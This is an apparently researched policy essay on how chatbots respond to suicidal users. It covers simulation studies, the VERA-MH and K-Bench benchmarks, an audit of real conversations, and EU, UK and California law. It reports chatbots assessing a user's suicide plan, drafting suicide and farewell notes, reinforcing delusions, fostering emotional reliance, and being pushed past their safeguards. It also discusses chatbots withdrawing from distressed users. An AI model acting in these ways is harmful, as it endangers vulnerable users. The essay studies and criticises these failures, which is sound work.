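Researchers who invent suicidal users risk writing what they imagine such people would say. To reduce that risk, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, as Axios reported. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real ones. Any relevant conversations that the developers' systems failed to recognise would be missing from the patterns. Transluce has published a dataset on this real use, along with its transcripts, user profiles, scoring rules and a template of its agreements with the developers. Outsiders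 can therefore check most of the work, but not the original scan.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support significantly more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models did worse overall and were less likely to direct users to other people, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

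Many of the remaining failures began when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide, and some helped with farewell notes to relatives. Creative writing is ambiguous, because novelists write about suicide and some people write about despair to cope with it, but a farewell note from someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts is much less so.

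Newer models were also more likely to urge the user to seek support while supplying the harmful material they had asked for in the same reply. Axios describes this as an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to give the harmful material alone. That seems right, but a safety test that only checks for a crisis number would pass such a reply even if it included a suicide note the user had requested.

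Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the API that developers use, where most outsiders run their tests. Apart from showing banners for crisis services, the apps were not generally safer. OpenAI's own tests leave out ChatGPT's extra safeguards, but based on Transluce's results, much of that protection may be the banner.

The comparison with GPT-4o is incomplete because OpenAI had withdrawn the model from ChatGPT, so Transluce could test it only through the developer API. The version Viktoria probably used may have behaved differently in the app.

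If Viktoria wrote the same things to a recent model, it would probably not assess her plan, and it would be much more likely to point her towards someone who could help. It is less clear whether it would draft a suicide note. ChatGPT drafted hers unasked, while the failures Transluce describes mostly follow a request, so a newer model might not bring up a note itself but might help her write one if she asked. ChatGPT treated a crisis as a task both when it drafted the note and when it assessed her plan. Newer models seem to have learned not to do this with the plan itself, but to have learned it less well for related tasks.

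In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm reported that 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and that the share doubled when its researchers tried to get round the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group campaigns for tighter rules, and its definition of harm also covers eating disorders and other topics, so its 41 per cent is not comparable with Transluce's near-zero rate for endorsing suicide. But the letter is the same failure that Transluce found, in a product that is supposed to have extra protection for children.

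### Whether the chatbot asks about the danger

OpenAI's compliance rate probably passes a harmless reply that never asks about the danger. Two other tests, VERA-MH and K-Bench, mark it down.

Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed the VERA-MH test for suicide risk alone. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented people, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. One language model plays each person in conversation with the chatbot. A second model then answers up to 35 short, mostly yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot did, starting with the most serious faults.

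The chatbot is rated on five points: whether it detected the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and was open about the limits of an AI. It gets the best rating for asking about risk only if it asks at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when one is needed. Failing to ask counts as a high potential for harm, the same category as giving out dangerous information. The requirement to ask matches the first step of the five-step standard.

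In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked whether the scoring could be trusted by having six experienced clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, meaning they disagreed about 23 per cent as much as expected by chance. The judging model's alpha against the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. Spring Health employed both the clinicians and the researchers, and the test has since changed, so it would be useful for outside researchers to repeat the check.

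Belli and colleagues used the newer version to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a separate profile for each model across the five points because they consider the subject too complex for one measure. This makes it harder to say which model did best, but a developer can see which question its model failed and try to correct it.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) tested far more models, 33 from 14 providers. It ran them in 125 configurations, each combining a model, its instructions and its reasoning setting. Each configuration faced the same 200 cases in conversations of up to 20 turns. In 160 of the cases, the risks included suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several together. The other 40 involved no such risk.

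Overall scores ranged from 81.19 to 98.96 out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored highest, but the leaders were only 0.01 points apart, so their order means nothing. When the researchers counted only how well a model judged and explored the risk, scores varied more, from 52.39 to 96.11, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

Nearly all of that spread came from exploration, meaning finding out what a helper needs to know about the danger. Exploration scores averaged 79.9, and the worst configuration scored 22.1, while clinical judgement scores averaged 99.8. Most models now respond sensibly to the risk a person has already described, but some rarely try to learn more about it. Instructions to behave like a therapist helped mainly the weaker models, and extra reasoning made no difference on average.

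A judging model marked K-Bench too and matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 per cent of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4 per cent. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians. But the two figures aren't comparable, because a consensus removes individual mistakes, so anyone will match it more often than they match a single colleague. If two clinicians each matched the consensus on 94.2 per cent of yes-or-no items, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other about 89 per cent of the time (0.942² + 0.058²). So the judge is roughly as reliable as one clinician. The judge did worse at rating the severity of suicide risk, matching the consensus on 77.5 per cent of ratings, but the clinicians agreed with each other on only 65.7 per cent.

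The team keeps K-Bench's cases and prompts private so that developers cannot train their models on them. VERA-MH is open, so anyone can inspect it, but developers can also prepare their models for it. Both choices are defensible, and it is better to have one test of each kind than two of the same kind.

GPT-5.2's results depended on what each test measured. It had the best suicide score in K-Bench, 96.4. The company Mpathic tests models with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. It singled out GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful responses, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher when helpfulness also counted, Axios reported. But GPT-5.2 directly answered more than half of the high-risk questions that Stamatis's team asked.

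These findings can all be true. In K-Bench and the role plays, the model is responding to a distressed person, while most of the 30 questions give no sign of who is asking. GPT-5.2 may protect people who show their distress and be much less careful with those who don't. That supports the five-step standard's fixed rule on means.

### An audit of real conversations

None of these tests shows how often things go wrong with real users. Stamatis and colleagues tried to find out for Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support, but they did not audit ChatGPT. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot.

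Ash has two separate protections. The conversational model is meant to recognise a risk and offer crisis services. A classifier checks only the user's messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. If a second, slower check confirms them, the app displays a banner with crisis services, and closer monitoring follows for up to five turns.

The team took 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, from users who had agreed to let their data be used for research. A judging model read each conversation four times. When it found signs of suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement. They found no case of suicide risk in which the user received no crisis resources. In three conversations, a user mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and Ash offered none. That is 0.015 per cent of all conversations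 and 0.38 per cent of those the judging model flagged.

Ash had done much worse on published test questions, with rates of 0.4 to 11.27 per cent for suicide and self-harm. The comparable rates for a general-purpose model were 29.0 to 54.4 per cent. Stamatis and colleagues argue that companies should therefore monitor real use continuously and rely less on fixed tests.

The recommendation is sound, but the contrast between the two sets of figures is weaker than it looks. The team ran the test questions on Ash's model without the classifier, while the real users had both. The upper figure of 11.27 per cent is the share of McBain's 30 questions that Ash answered directly, including the harmless ones, so many of those "failures" may have been good answers. The audit also counted a conversation as safe if crisis resources appeared in it, so it would have passed a reply that gave a telephone number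 but also helped with a farewell note, the combination Transluce found.

The psychologists also never saw conversations that both the judging model and the classifier had missed. For the December sample, they saw only conversations the judging model had flagged in at least three of its four readings, so more could have been missed. The authors call their failure rate a lower bound.

Even the finding of zero failures is less certain than it seems. The published percentages imply that the judging model flagged about 790 conversations. If all of them had involved suicide risk, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.4 per cent (3 divided by 790, a standard rule for 95 per cent confidence). Some involved only self-harm or nothing serious, so the uncertainty is greater.

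Still, no outside test of ChatGPT provides this kind of evidence. A small company obtained its users' consent, had psychologists read real conversations and published the misses. OpenAI has far more data and money. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have to take the few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic at face value, because almost nothing else describes chatbot use on this scale.

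### Staying in the conversation or withdrawing

A chatbot scores higher on these tests if it keeps a suicidal person talking, and OpenAI's rules also favor this. Adam Raine's parents and Wojciech Pichowicz would rather the chatbot ended the conversation.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on withdrawal. In July 2025, 43 American clinicians and trainees played fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Each message added one risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital. After each reply, the participant marked whether the model had named the risk, shown concern, encouraged contact with others, offered a specific service and invited the person to keep talking.

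Across 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite further conversation as risk factors accumulated. It also often failed to acknowledge what the person had disclosed. Judd and colleagues argue that someone in crisis may take this as dismissal or abandonment and stop looking for help. They point out that people often turn to chatbots because they expect no stigma, which would make a sudden loss of warmth more hurtful.

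They also draw on research from ordinary care. Asking people about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A review of nearly 50 years of prevention research found that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it.

This makes a good case against silence and evasion, but people asked the questions and gave the treatments, and they could act on what they heard. The experiment covered only one model, which isn't used in ChatGPT. Each extra message also added a risk factor, so it's unclear whether the model pulled back because of the conversation's length or the danger. Clinicians played the users, so they could record that the model pulled back, but not how that feels to someone who is suicidal.

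Researchers from Sentio University worked on that experiment. *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, the university's own account of related tests, also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that because an AI has little capacity to keep anyone safe, it might be more responsible for it to stop and firmly insist that the person contact someone they trust or a crisis service. Sentio considers the question open.

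In a RAND survey cited by MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, 13.1 per cent of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7 per cent of them found the advice somewhat or very helpful. Stamatis and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and distress. But the RAND survey covers everyday worries as well as crises, and sycophantic models are good at producing advice that people like.

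Viktoria's case is the main warning against treating staying with a user as a complete answer, because ChatGPT stayed with her and suggested itself as an alternative to other people. Such emotional reliance builds over weeks, so a 20-turn test cannot detect it. Vowels and colleagues cite research in which the link between heavy chatbot use and wellbeing depends on a person's offline relationships, so six hours a day might be fairly harmless for one user and isolating for another.

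Much of the disagreement depends on how good the next reply is likely to be. If a model might endorse a user's plan, the user is safer without it. GPT-4o did this at least some of the time in July 2025, and the Raines' demand makes most sense for that model. Newer models rarely do it, so keeping someone in the conversation is less risky than it was, but abandoning them is as risky as before.

On present evidence, a chatbot should keep talking with the user through the crisis and use the time to get another person involved. It can ask about the danger, help the user write a message to a friend, and stay while they call. It doesn't need to offer itself as a companion for the following month. A trial could settle whether this works better than a firm referral by giving consenting users one or the other and asking a week later whether they had spoken to anyone. None of the published tests is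 a trial of this kind.

### What a simulated user can show

Simulated users are very good for comparing models because the same person can bring the same crisis to 77 models without anyone getting hurt. That makes the fall in open encouragement of suicide since GPT-4o one of the firmer findings about newer models. Simulations can also show, before the public uses a new version, that it is worse than the previous one.

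It is less clear how closely these simulated users resemble real people. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote grammatical replies several paragraphs long and thanked the chatbot profusely, until the developers instructed them to write more naturally and to leave when they were getting nothing useful. Clinicians who rated the results had mixed opinions on their realism. *SimAI* (2026) built its simulated patients from a map of how a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, and 30 professionals and trainees who interviewed them found them more authentic than earlier kinds. Even so, a simulated patient that convinces a clinician may not write the way a suicidal person writes to a chatbot.

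Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated messages directly with those of real users and found substantial overlap. However, the 50 real conversations included nobody at risk, because the original studies had excluded such people. The comparison therefore supports the realism of K-Bench's calm simulated users but does not test whether its suicidal ones are realistic.

Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles because a model playing a person of a specified race may fall back on stereotypes. That was probably wise, but it means VERA-MH cannot show whether some racial groups get worse help than others.

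Most simulated users also have no history with the chatbot. VERA-MH starts every conversation without memories of earlier ones and assesses only the text of the replies, so it does not cover banners, alerts or human reviewers. Testing those safeguards requires using the app itself. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes such a test by the charity Common Sense Media, in which testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. They wrote about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no alert reached the parent.

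Tests of this size can also miss rare failures. If a model did something dangerous in one crisis conversation out of 2,000, Transluce would have about a 72 per cent chance of never seeing it in the 650 or so conversations it held with each version. The same rate would affect about 600 of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, even if each had only one such conversation.

Tests built on real transcripts, like the one by Moore and colleagues, don't rely on invented users. But neither these tests nor those with simulated users can measure the most important outcome, whether the person was safer afterwards. A simulated user's acceptance of a helpline number doesn't show that a real person would call it. Viktoria's recovery began when she showed the messages to her mother, and a test that ended with ChatGPT's last reply would not have recorded that.

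## What the law requires in the EU, Britain and California

When Viktoria asked ChatGPT about suicide in July 2025, the European Union, Britain and California all lacked a law written for chatbots that talk with suicidal people. California has since passed one, and Britain has given ministers the power to make rules. In the EU, where Viktoria lived, several general laws overlap.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the company didn't intend this.

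Viktoria's circumstances fit much of this definition. She was a refugee who had lost her job, and a lasting mental illness can count as a disability. She did not act on ChatGPT's advice, but likely harm is enough. It is less clear whether ChatGPT "exploited" her vulnerability. The word might describe a chatbot designed to hold lonely people's attention to their detriment, but it fits less well if ChatGPT gave dangerous replies because its safety training failed. A regulator would therefore probably need evidence about OpenAI's design decisions as well as the transcripts.

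The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, five months before the conversations about suicide. The rules on fines, which can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, started only on 2 August 2025, and Poland had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. Even a clear breach in July would therefore have been hard to punish. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation.

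Since August 2026 the Act has required companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. This would not have helped Viktoria, because she already knew. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The proposal did not change the ban, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people confide in it.

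A lesser-known duty, which may prove more useful, requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health, to the Commission's AI Office. It has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, such as GPT-4o.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It was the first AI chatbot classified this way (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

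By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The European Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because the service is established in Ireland, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* notes that fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

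It is unclear whether these duties cover a conversation like Viktoria's. The 159.1 million are people who use ChatGPT's search function, and she was confiding in a chatbot, which need not involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they say the chat function is arguably one. That seems the better reading, since the same model writes both kinds of reply and users move between them without noticing. If OpenAI disagrees, the Commission or a court will have to decide.

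If the broader reading prevails, the DSA could provide much of the outside scrutiny ChatGPT has lacked. OpenAI would have to commission independent audits of how it handles risks to mental well-being, and approved researchers could request internal data to check whether its safeguards work. But these duties concern the system as a whole. The DSA does not prescribe what ChatGPT should write to a suicidal person, and a company can meet its duties even if its chatbot still gives some bad replies.

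A user can complain to the regulator in their own country and can seek compensation for damage caused by a breach. In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the bill to implement the DSA, which set back the complaint route there. Viktoria could not rely on the new duties anyway, because in July 2025 ChatGPT had only the general obligations of an ordinary search engine, which do not include assessing risks to users' well-being.

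### Getting the records

Data protection law would probably help Viktoria most today. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone in the EU can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. OpenAI has to answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The complaint her mother sent to customer support had no such deadline.

Viktoria can already read her own messages, so the more valuable records are those she has never seen. They could include any memories ChatGPT stored about her, any classifier scores for her messages and any notes from the safety review. OpenAI could hold back material that would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, but it could not refuse the whole request for that reason. If it had deleted the records, it would at least have to confirm that it no longer held them.

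If OpenAI did not comply, Viktoria could complain to the Polish data protection authority, which would normally work with its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. She could also sue in Poland for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the GDPR. But the harm has to come from how OpenAI handled her data, and a dangerous reply is not automatically a data protection breach. Her best argument might be that ChatGPT's unfounded claims about her brain chemistry broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, though this would be an indirect way to seek compensation for advice about suicide.

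### Why the new liability rules come too late

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would address the harm more directly. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. That leaves OpenAI little room to argue that ChatGPT is a service, as it can against the Raines in California.

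The directive also covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Viktoria said the replies immediately made her feel worse, but she would need medical evidence of an injury, such as a diagnosed illness getting worse. She would also have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier by allowing a court to order a company to disclose evidence and to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

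The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Viktoria's conversations took place 17 months earlier, with a model that was already on the market, so the old rules govern them whenever she sues. How the date applies to newer versions of ChatGPT may be disputed, because OpenAI updates the product continually. The directive treats a substantial modification as a new product, so it should cover a major model released next year but may not cover a small change to an existing one.

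EU countries have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and it is unclear whether Poland will do so in time. Until it does, a person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Poland's existing product liability rules cover movable things and electricity, so they are poorly suited to a chatbot.

For the 2025 conversations, that leaves ordinary Polish negligence law. Viktoria would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault and that its fault harmed her health. She generally has three years from when she learned of the harm and who was responsible, so she may have until about July 2028 to sue. Polish criminal law offers less, because the offence of persuading or helping someone to take their own life requires at least an attempt, and ChatGPT's advice did not lead Viktoria to make one.

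### Britain: an offence that needs intent

Under the Suicide Act 1961, it is an offence in England and Wales to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. The offence does not require a death or an attempt, so Viktoria's survival would not have ruled it out if she had lived in England. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

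ChatGPT's assessment of her plan was surely capable of encouraging suicide. But a language model cannot commit a crime, and prosecutors would have to find a person who intended to encourage it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made companies easier to prosecute from June 2026, because an organisation now commits an offence when a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. Prosecutors must still prove intent, and an OpenAI manager who approved an overly agreeable model may have been careless without wanting a user to die.

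Intent is also a problem under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a priority offence under the Act, so services must take active steps against it. To treat a message as illegal, a service needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including intent. For a bot's message, the relevant intent is that of whoever controls the bot. OpenAI could therefore argue that even the worst of the replies to Viktoria was not illegal content.

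In a March 2026 debate, published as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked the government to drop the requirement to prove human intent for AI-generated content. A bot does not intend harm, he said, "but it can be designed to cause it". Without this change, Britain could extend the Act to every chatbot and still fail to cover replies like those Viktoria received.

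### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act reaches

The Act dates from before most people used chatbots, and it covers them only through older categories. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases for its replies, and does not generate pornography. ChatGPT searches the web, so the Act covers it at least partly as a search service. As in the EU, it is less clear whether this coverage extends to a reply the model wrote without searching.

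The gap became a political issue after people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the scandal. In February 2026 the UK government announced an amendment that would let it require the remaining chatbots to protect users from illegal content.

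Parliament then disagreed about how to do it. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, proposed her own amendments on chatbots. In a Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones defended the government's preference for a power to make regulations later. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argues that chatbots work differently from search engines and social media, that ministers first need to consult and gather evidence, and that regulations can keep pace with the technology. These are fair points, but the government's approach left users waiting for protection that Parliament could have written into the Act that spring.

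The power became law on 29 April 2026. It lets ministers apply the duties on illegal content to AI services, give Ofcom powers to investigate and fine them, and amend the Act's provisions on bots, which could solve the problem of intent. Ministers do not have to do any of this, but they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put forward draft regulations. In early December no such regulations appeared to be in force.

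The power is also limited to illegal content and the use of AI for serious offences. For an adult like Viktoria, it could be used to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, but not to require it to ask about danger or suggest a doctor. The existing Act protects children more broadly, including from legal content that promotes suicide.

In July 2026 the British government promised further protections for children in its response to a public consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). It said it would make breaks from chatbots compulsory for everyone under 18 and act against chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice. It might also ban children from some chatbots. The medicines regulator can already act against products that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. ChatGPT seems to fall outside that remit, even though it gave Viktoria something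 close to a diagnosis, because OpenAI does not market it for those purposes.

Under the Crime and Policing Act, coroners in England and Wales will also usually have to notify Ofcom of a child's death within five working days, so that it can order online services to preserve the child's data. Most of this section of the Act was not yet in force in the summer of 2026. It would help families who, like Leo Barber's, cannot open a child's account, but ministers can select services for automatic preservation orders only if the Online Safety Act already regulates them. The provider of a chatbot outside that Act could delete the conversations before anybody asked for them.

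### Whether Ofcom can act quickly

John Carr, the online safety adviser, doubted that Ofcom had the resources to act quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which is enough to matter to OpenAI. *Growing up in the online world*, the UK government consultation paper that preceded the July response, says Ofcom has also used the Act against a pro-suicide forum.

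Carr's criticism is plausible, but the Grok case suggests that Ofcom's more immediate obstacle was a lack of legal power, since more staff could not have helped it enforce duties that did not apply. The new regulations could also ease Ofcom's shortage of money, because ministers may make AI companies pay the fees that fund its online safety work. If Ofcom is still slow once it has the powers and the fees, that would support Carr's criticism.

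For now, Ofcom's work on companion chatbots is mainly research. On 24 November 2026 it published a discussion paper, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), and new survey results. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. This research can justify new rules, but it does not require companies to change their products.

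An injured user in Britain gets no compensation under the Online Safety Act. They could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that breaching it caused a physical injury or recognised psychiatric illness. British product liability law does not require proof of carelessness, but it was written for goods and may not cover software used online.

### California's law on companion chatbots

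California's SB 243 is the only one of these laws that deals directly with suicidal users. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available to a user in California, wherever they are based.

California's law, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human characteristics and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, video game bots that discuss only the game, and most voice-controlled speakers.

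ChatGPT probably falls under this definition. It converses in a human-like way and can remember details from earlier chats. Viktoria confided in it for months, which shows that it can meet social needs, even if it does so badly. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so OpenAI could not rule ChatGPT out just by arguing that it built it as a general assistant. The exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots that people use for nothing else. *California companion chatbot bill*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, also says the law may affect chatbots not designed purely for social interaction. No court appears to have decided the question.

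A company covered by the law may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. These requirements cover adult users as well as children. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Viktoria, at 20, would not have been entitled to these reminders, even when she wrote to ChatGPT for six hours a day.

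If the law had applied to Viktoria's conversations, the missing referral would have been the clearest breach. ChatGPT's assessment of her plan and the note it drafted are harder to judge, because the law requires the company to maintain a protocol but does not say that every failure of the protocol is a violation. Her lawyers could argue that a protocol that allows such replies does not count as one. Of the five steps expected of a good first response, the law covers the referral and, in part, withholding dangerous content. It does not require a chatbot to ask directly about suicide, assess urgency or encourage contact with someone the user trusts.

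From 1 July 2027 companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. That number will be difficult to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in danger, that detection had improved or that the chatbot had begun to flag harmless messages. The count will also exclude people who should have received a referral and did not.

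An earlier version of the bill required outside audits. A later version replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support because of this and other changes, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An auditor could have looked for the missed cases.

The law relies heavily on injured people to enforce it. Someone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can ask a court to order changes and can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law firm ZwillGen notes that plaintiffs do not have to prove a financial loss, and that damages could add up over repeated interactions. If a court treated each of 20 missed referrals as a separate violation, the minimum would be $20,000. That is a modest sum for OpenAI, but lawyers could still find it worthwhile to take a case in which nobody died because they could recover their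 fees.

Viktoria could not use the law because her conversations took place before it came into force and she was writing from Poland. Californian legislators have since proposed further bills, including one on "crisis interruption pauses", which LegiPlex's *Companion chatbots* lists as AB 1988.

### The case against strict rules

A badly designed rule could lead companies to make their chatbots stop talking to suicidal users. Suppose one in 1,000 replies to these users breaks the law and costs the company $1,000. The expected cost is $1 per reply, probably much more than the company earns from it, while a refusal with a helpline number costs almost nothing. A cautious company would therefore have its chatbot end the conversation at the first mention of suicide. A compulsory pause could have the same effect, depending on what the user saw during it.

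This is a strong objection to rules that punish only harmful content, but not to all regulation. Goel and colleagues found that a protocol written with clinicians made replies far better without relying on refusals, so companies do not have to choose between giving dangerous answers and refusing to answer. A law could also treat abandoning someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts as a failure. SB 243 does not go that far, but it requires a referral, which rules out a bare refusal.

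Privacy is harder to reconcile with safety. SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, which means analysing what users write. EU law gives special protection to conclusions about someone's mental health, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process them. But OpenAI's classifiers already analyse messages, so banning safety monitoring would not make the conversations private. It makes more sense to limit how long a company keeps the results and to forbid using them for advertising or anything else besides safety. SB 243 takes a small step in this direction by keeping personal information out of the yearly reports.

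Some people would also lose a confidant. Saltz and Leibowicz cite estimates that more than one in five American adults live with a mental illness, and that 73 per cent of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, where professional help is often scarce. In the British government's consultation, 18 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 21 said that young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support. Viktoria also had few alternatives after she left hospital.

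But a ban on helping with suicide plans doesn't take away anything such people need. ChatGPT could have refused to assess Viktoria's plan and still listened to her, asked whether she was safe and helped her look for a doctor. The objection is stronger against bans on whole services and strict limits on how long adults may chat. Such restrictions are easier to justify for children, because a companion chatbot that isolates them from their parents can do serious harm before anyone mentions suicide.

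Companies also object to the burden. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119, a 2026 bill on children and companion chatbots, says trade associations complained that its duties were too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network complained that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. In Britain, Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned in *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'* that special rules for chatbots would complicate an Act he considers too prescriptive already.

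Detailed rules about wording would be a mistake, since even clinicians often disagree about particular replies. Cost is a weaker argument against basic protections. Character.AI was a start-up too, and a suicidal teenager is in just as much danger when the company is small. Regulators could vary the paperwork by company size, as Britain's new power allows, and apply the same ban on encouraging suicide to every company.

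A sensible law would require chatbots never to help with a suicide plan, to refer the user to a service they can reach, and to stay available in the meantime. Independent auditors would test how often chatbots comply. California imposes some of these duties but doesn't require independent audits. The EU may soon require such audits, but without these specific duties. The table compares the laws as they stood in early December 2026.

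| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | What a user can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Do not exploit vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm | National authorities | An official complaint, but no compensation under the Act |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks to well-being, by January 2027 for ChatGPT | European Commission with the Irish regulator | Compensation for damage caused by a breach |
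| EU: GDPR | Handle personal data lawfully and provide a copy on request | Data protection authorities and courts | Their data, and compensation for a breach |
| EU: Product Liability Directive | Do not supply defective products, including software, after 9 December 2026 | National courts | Compensation, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| England and Wales: Suicide Act | Do not intentionally encourage or assist suicide | Police and prosecutors | No claim for damages under the Act |
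| UK: Online Safety Act | Protect users from illegal content, if the chatbot is in scope | Ofcom | A complaint to the company, but no compensation under the Act |
| California: SB 243 | Maintain a suicide protocol and refer users to crisis services | Mainly injured users, through the courts | A court order, at least $1,000 per violation and legal fees |
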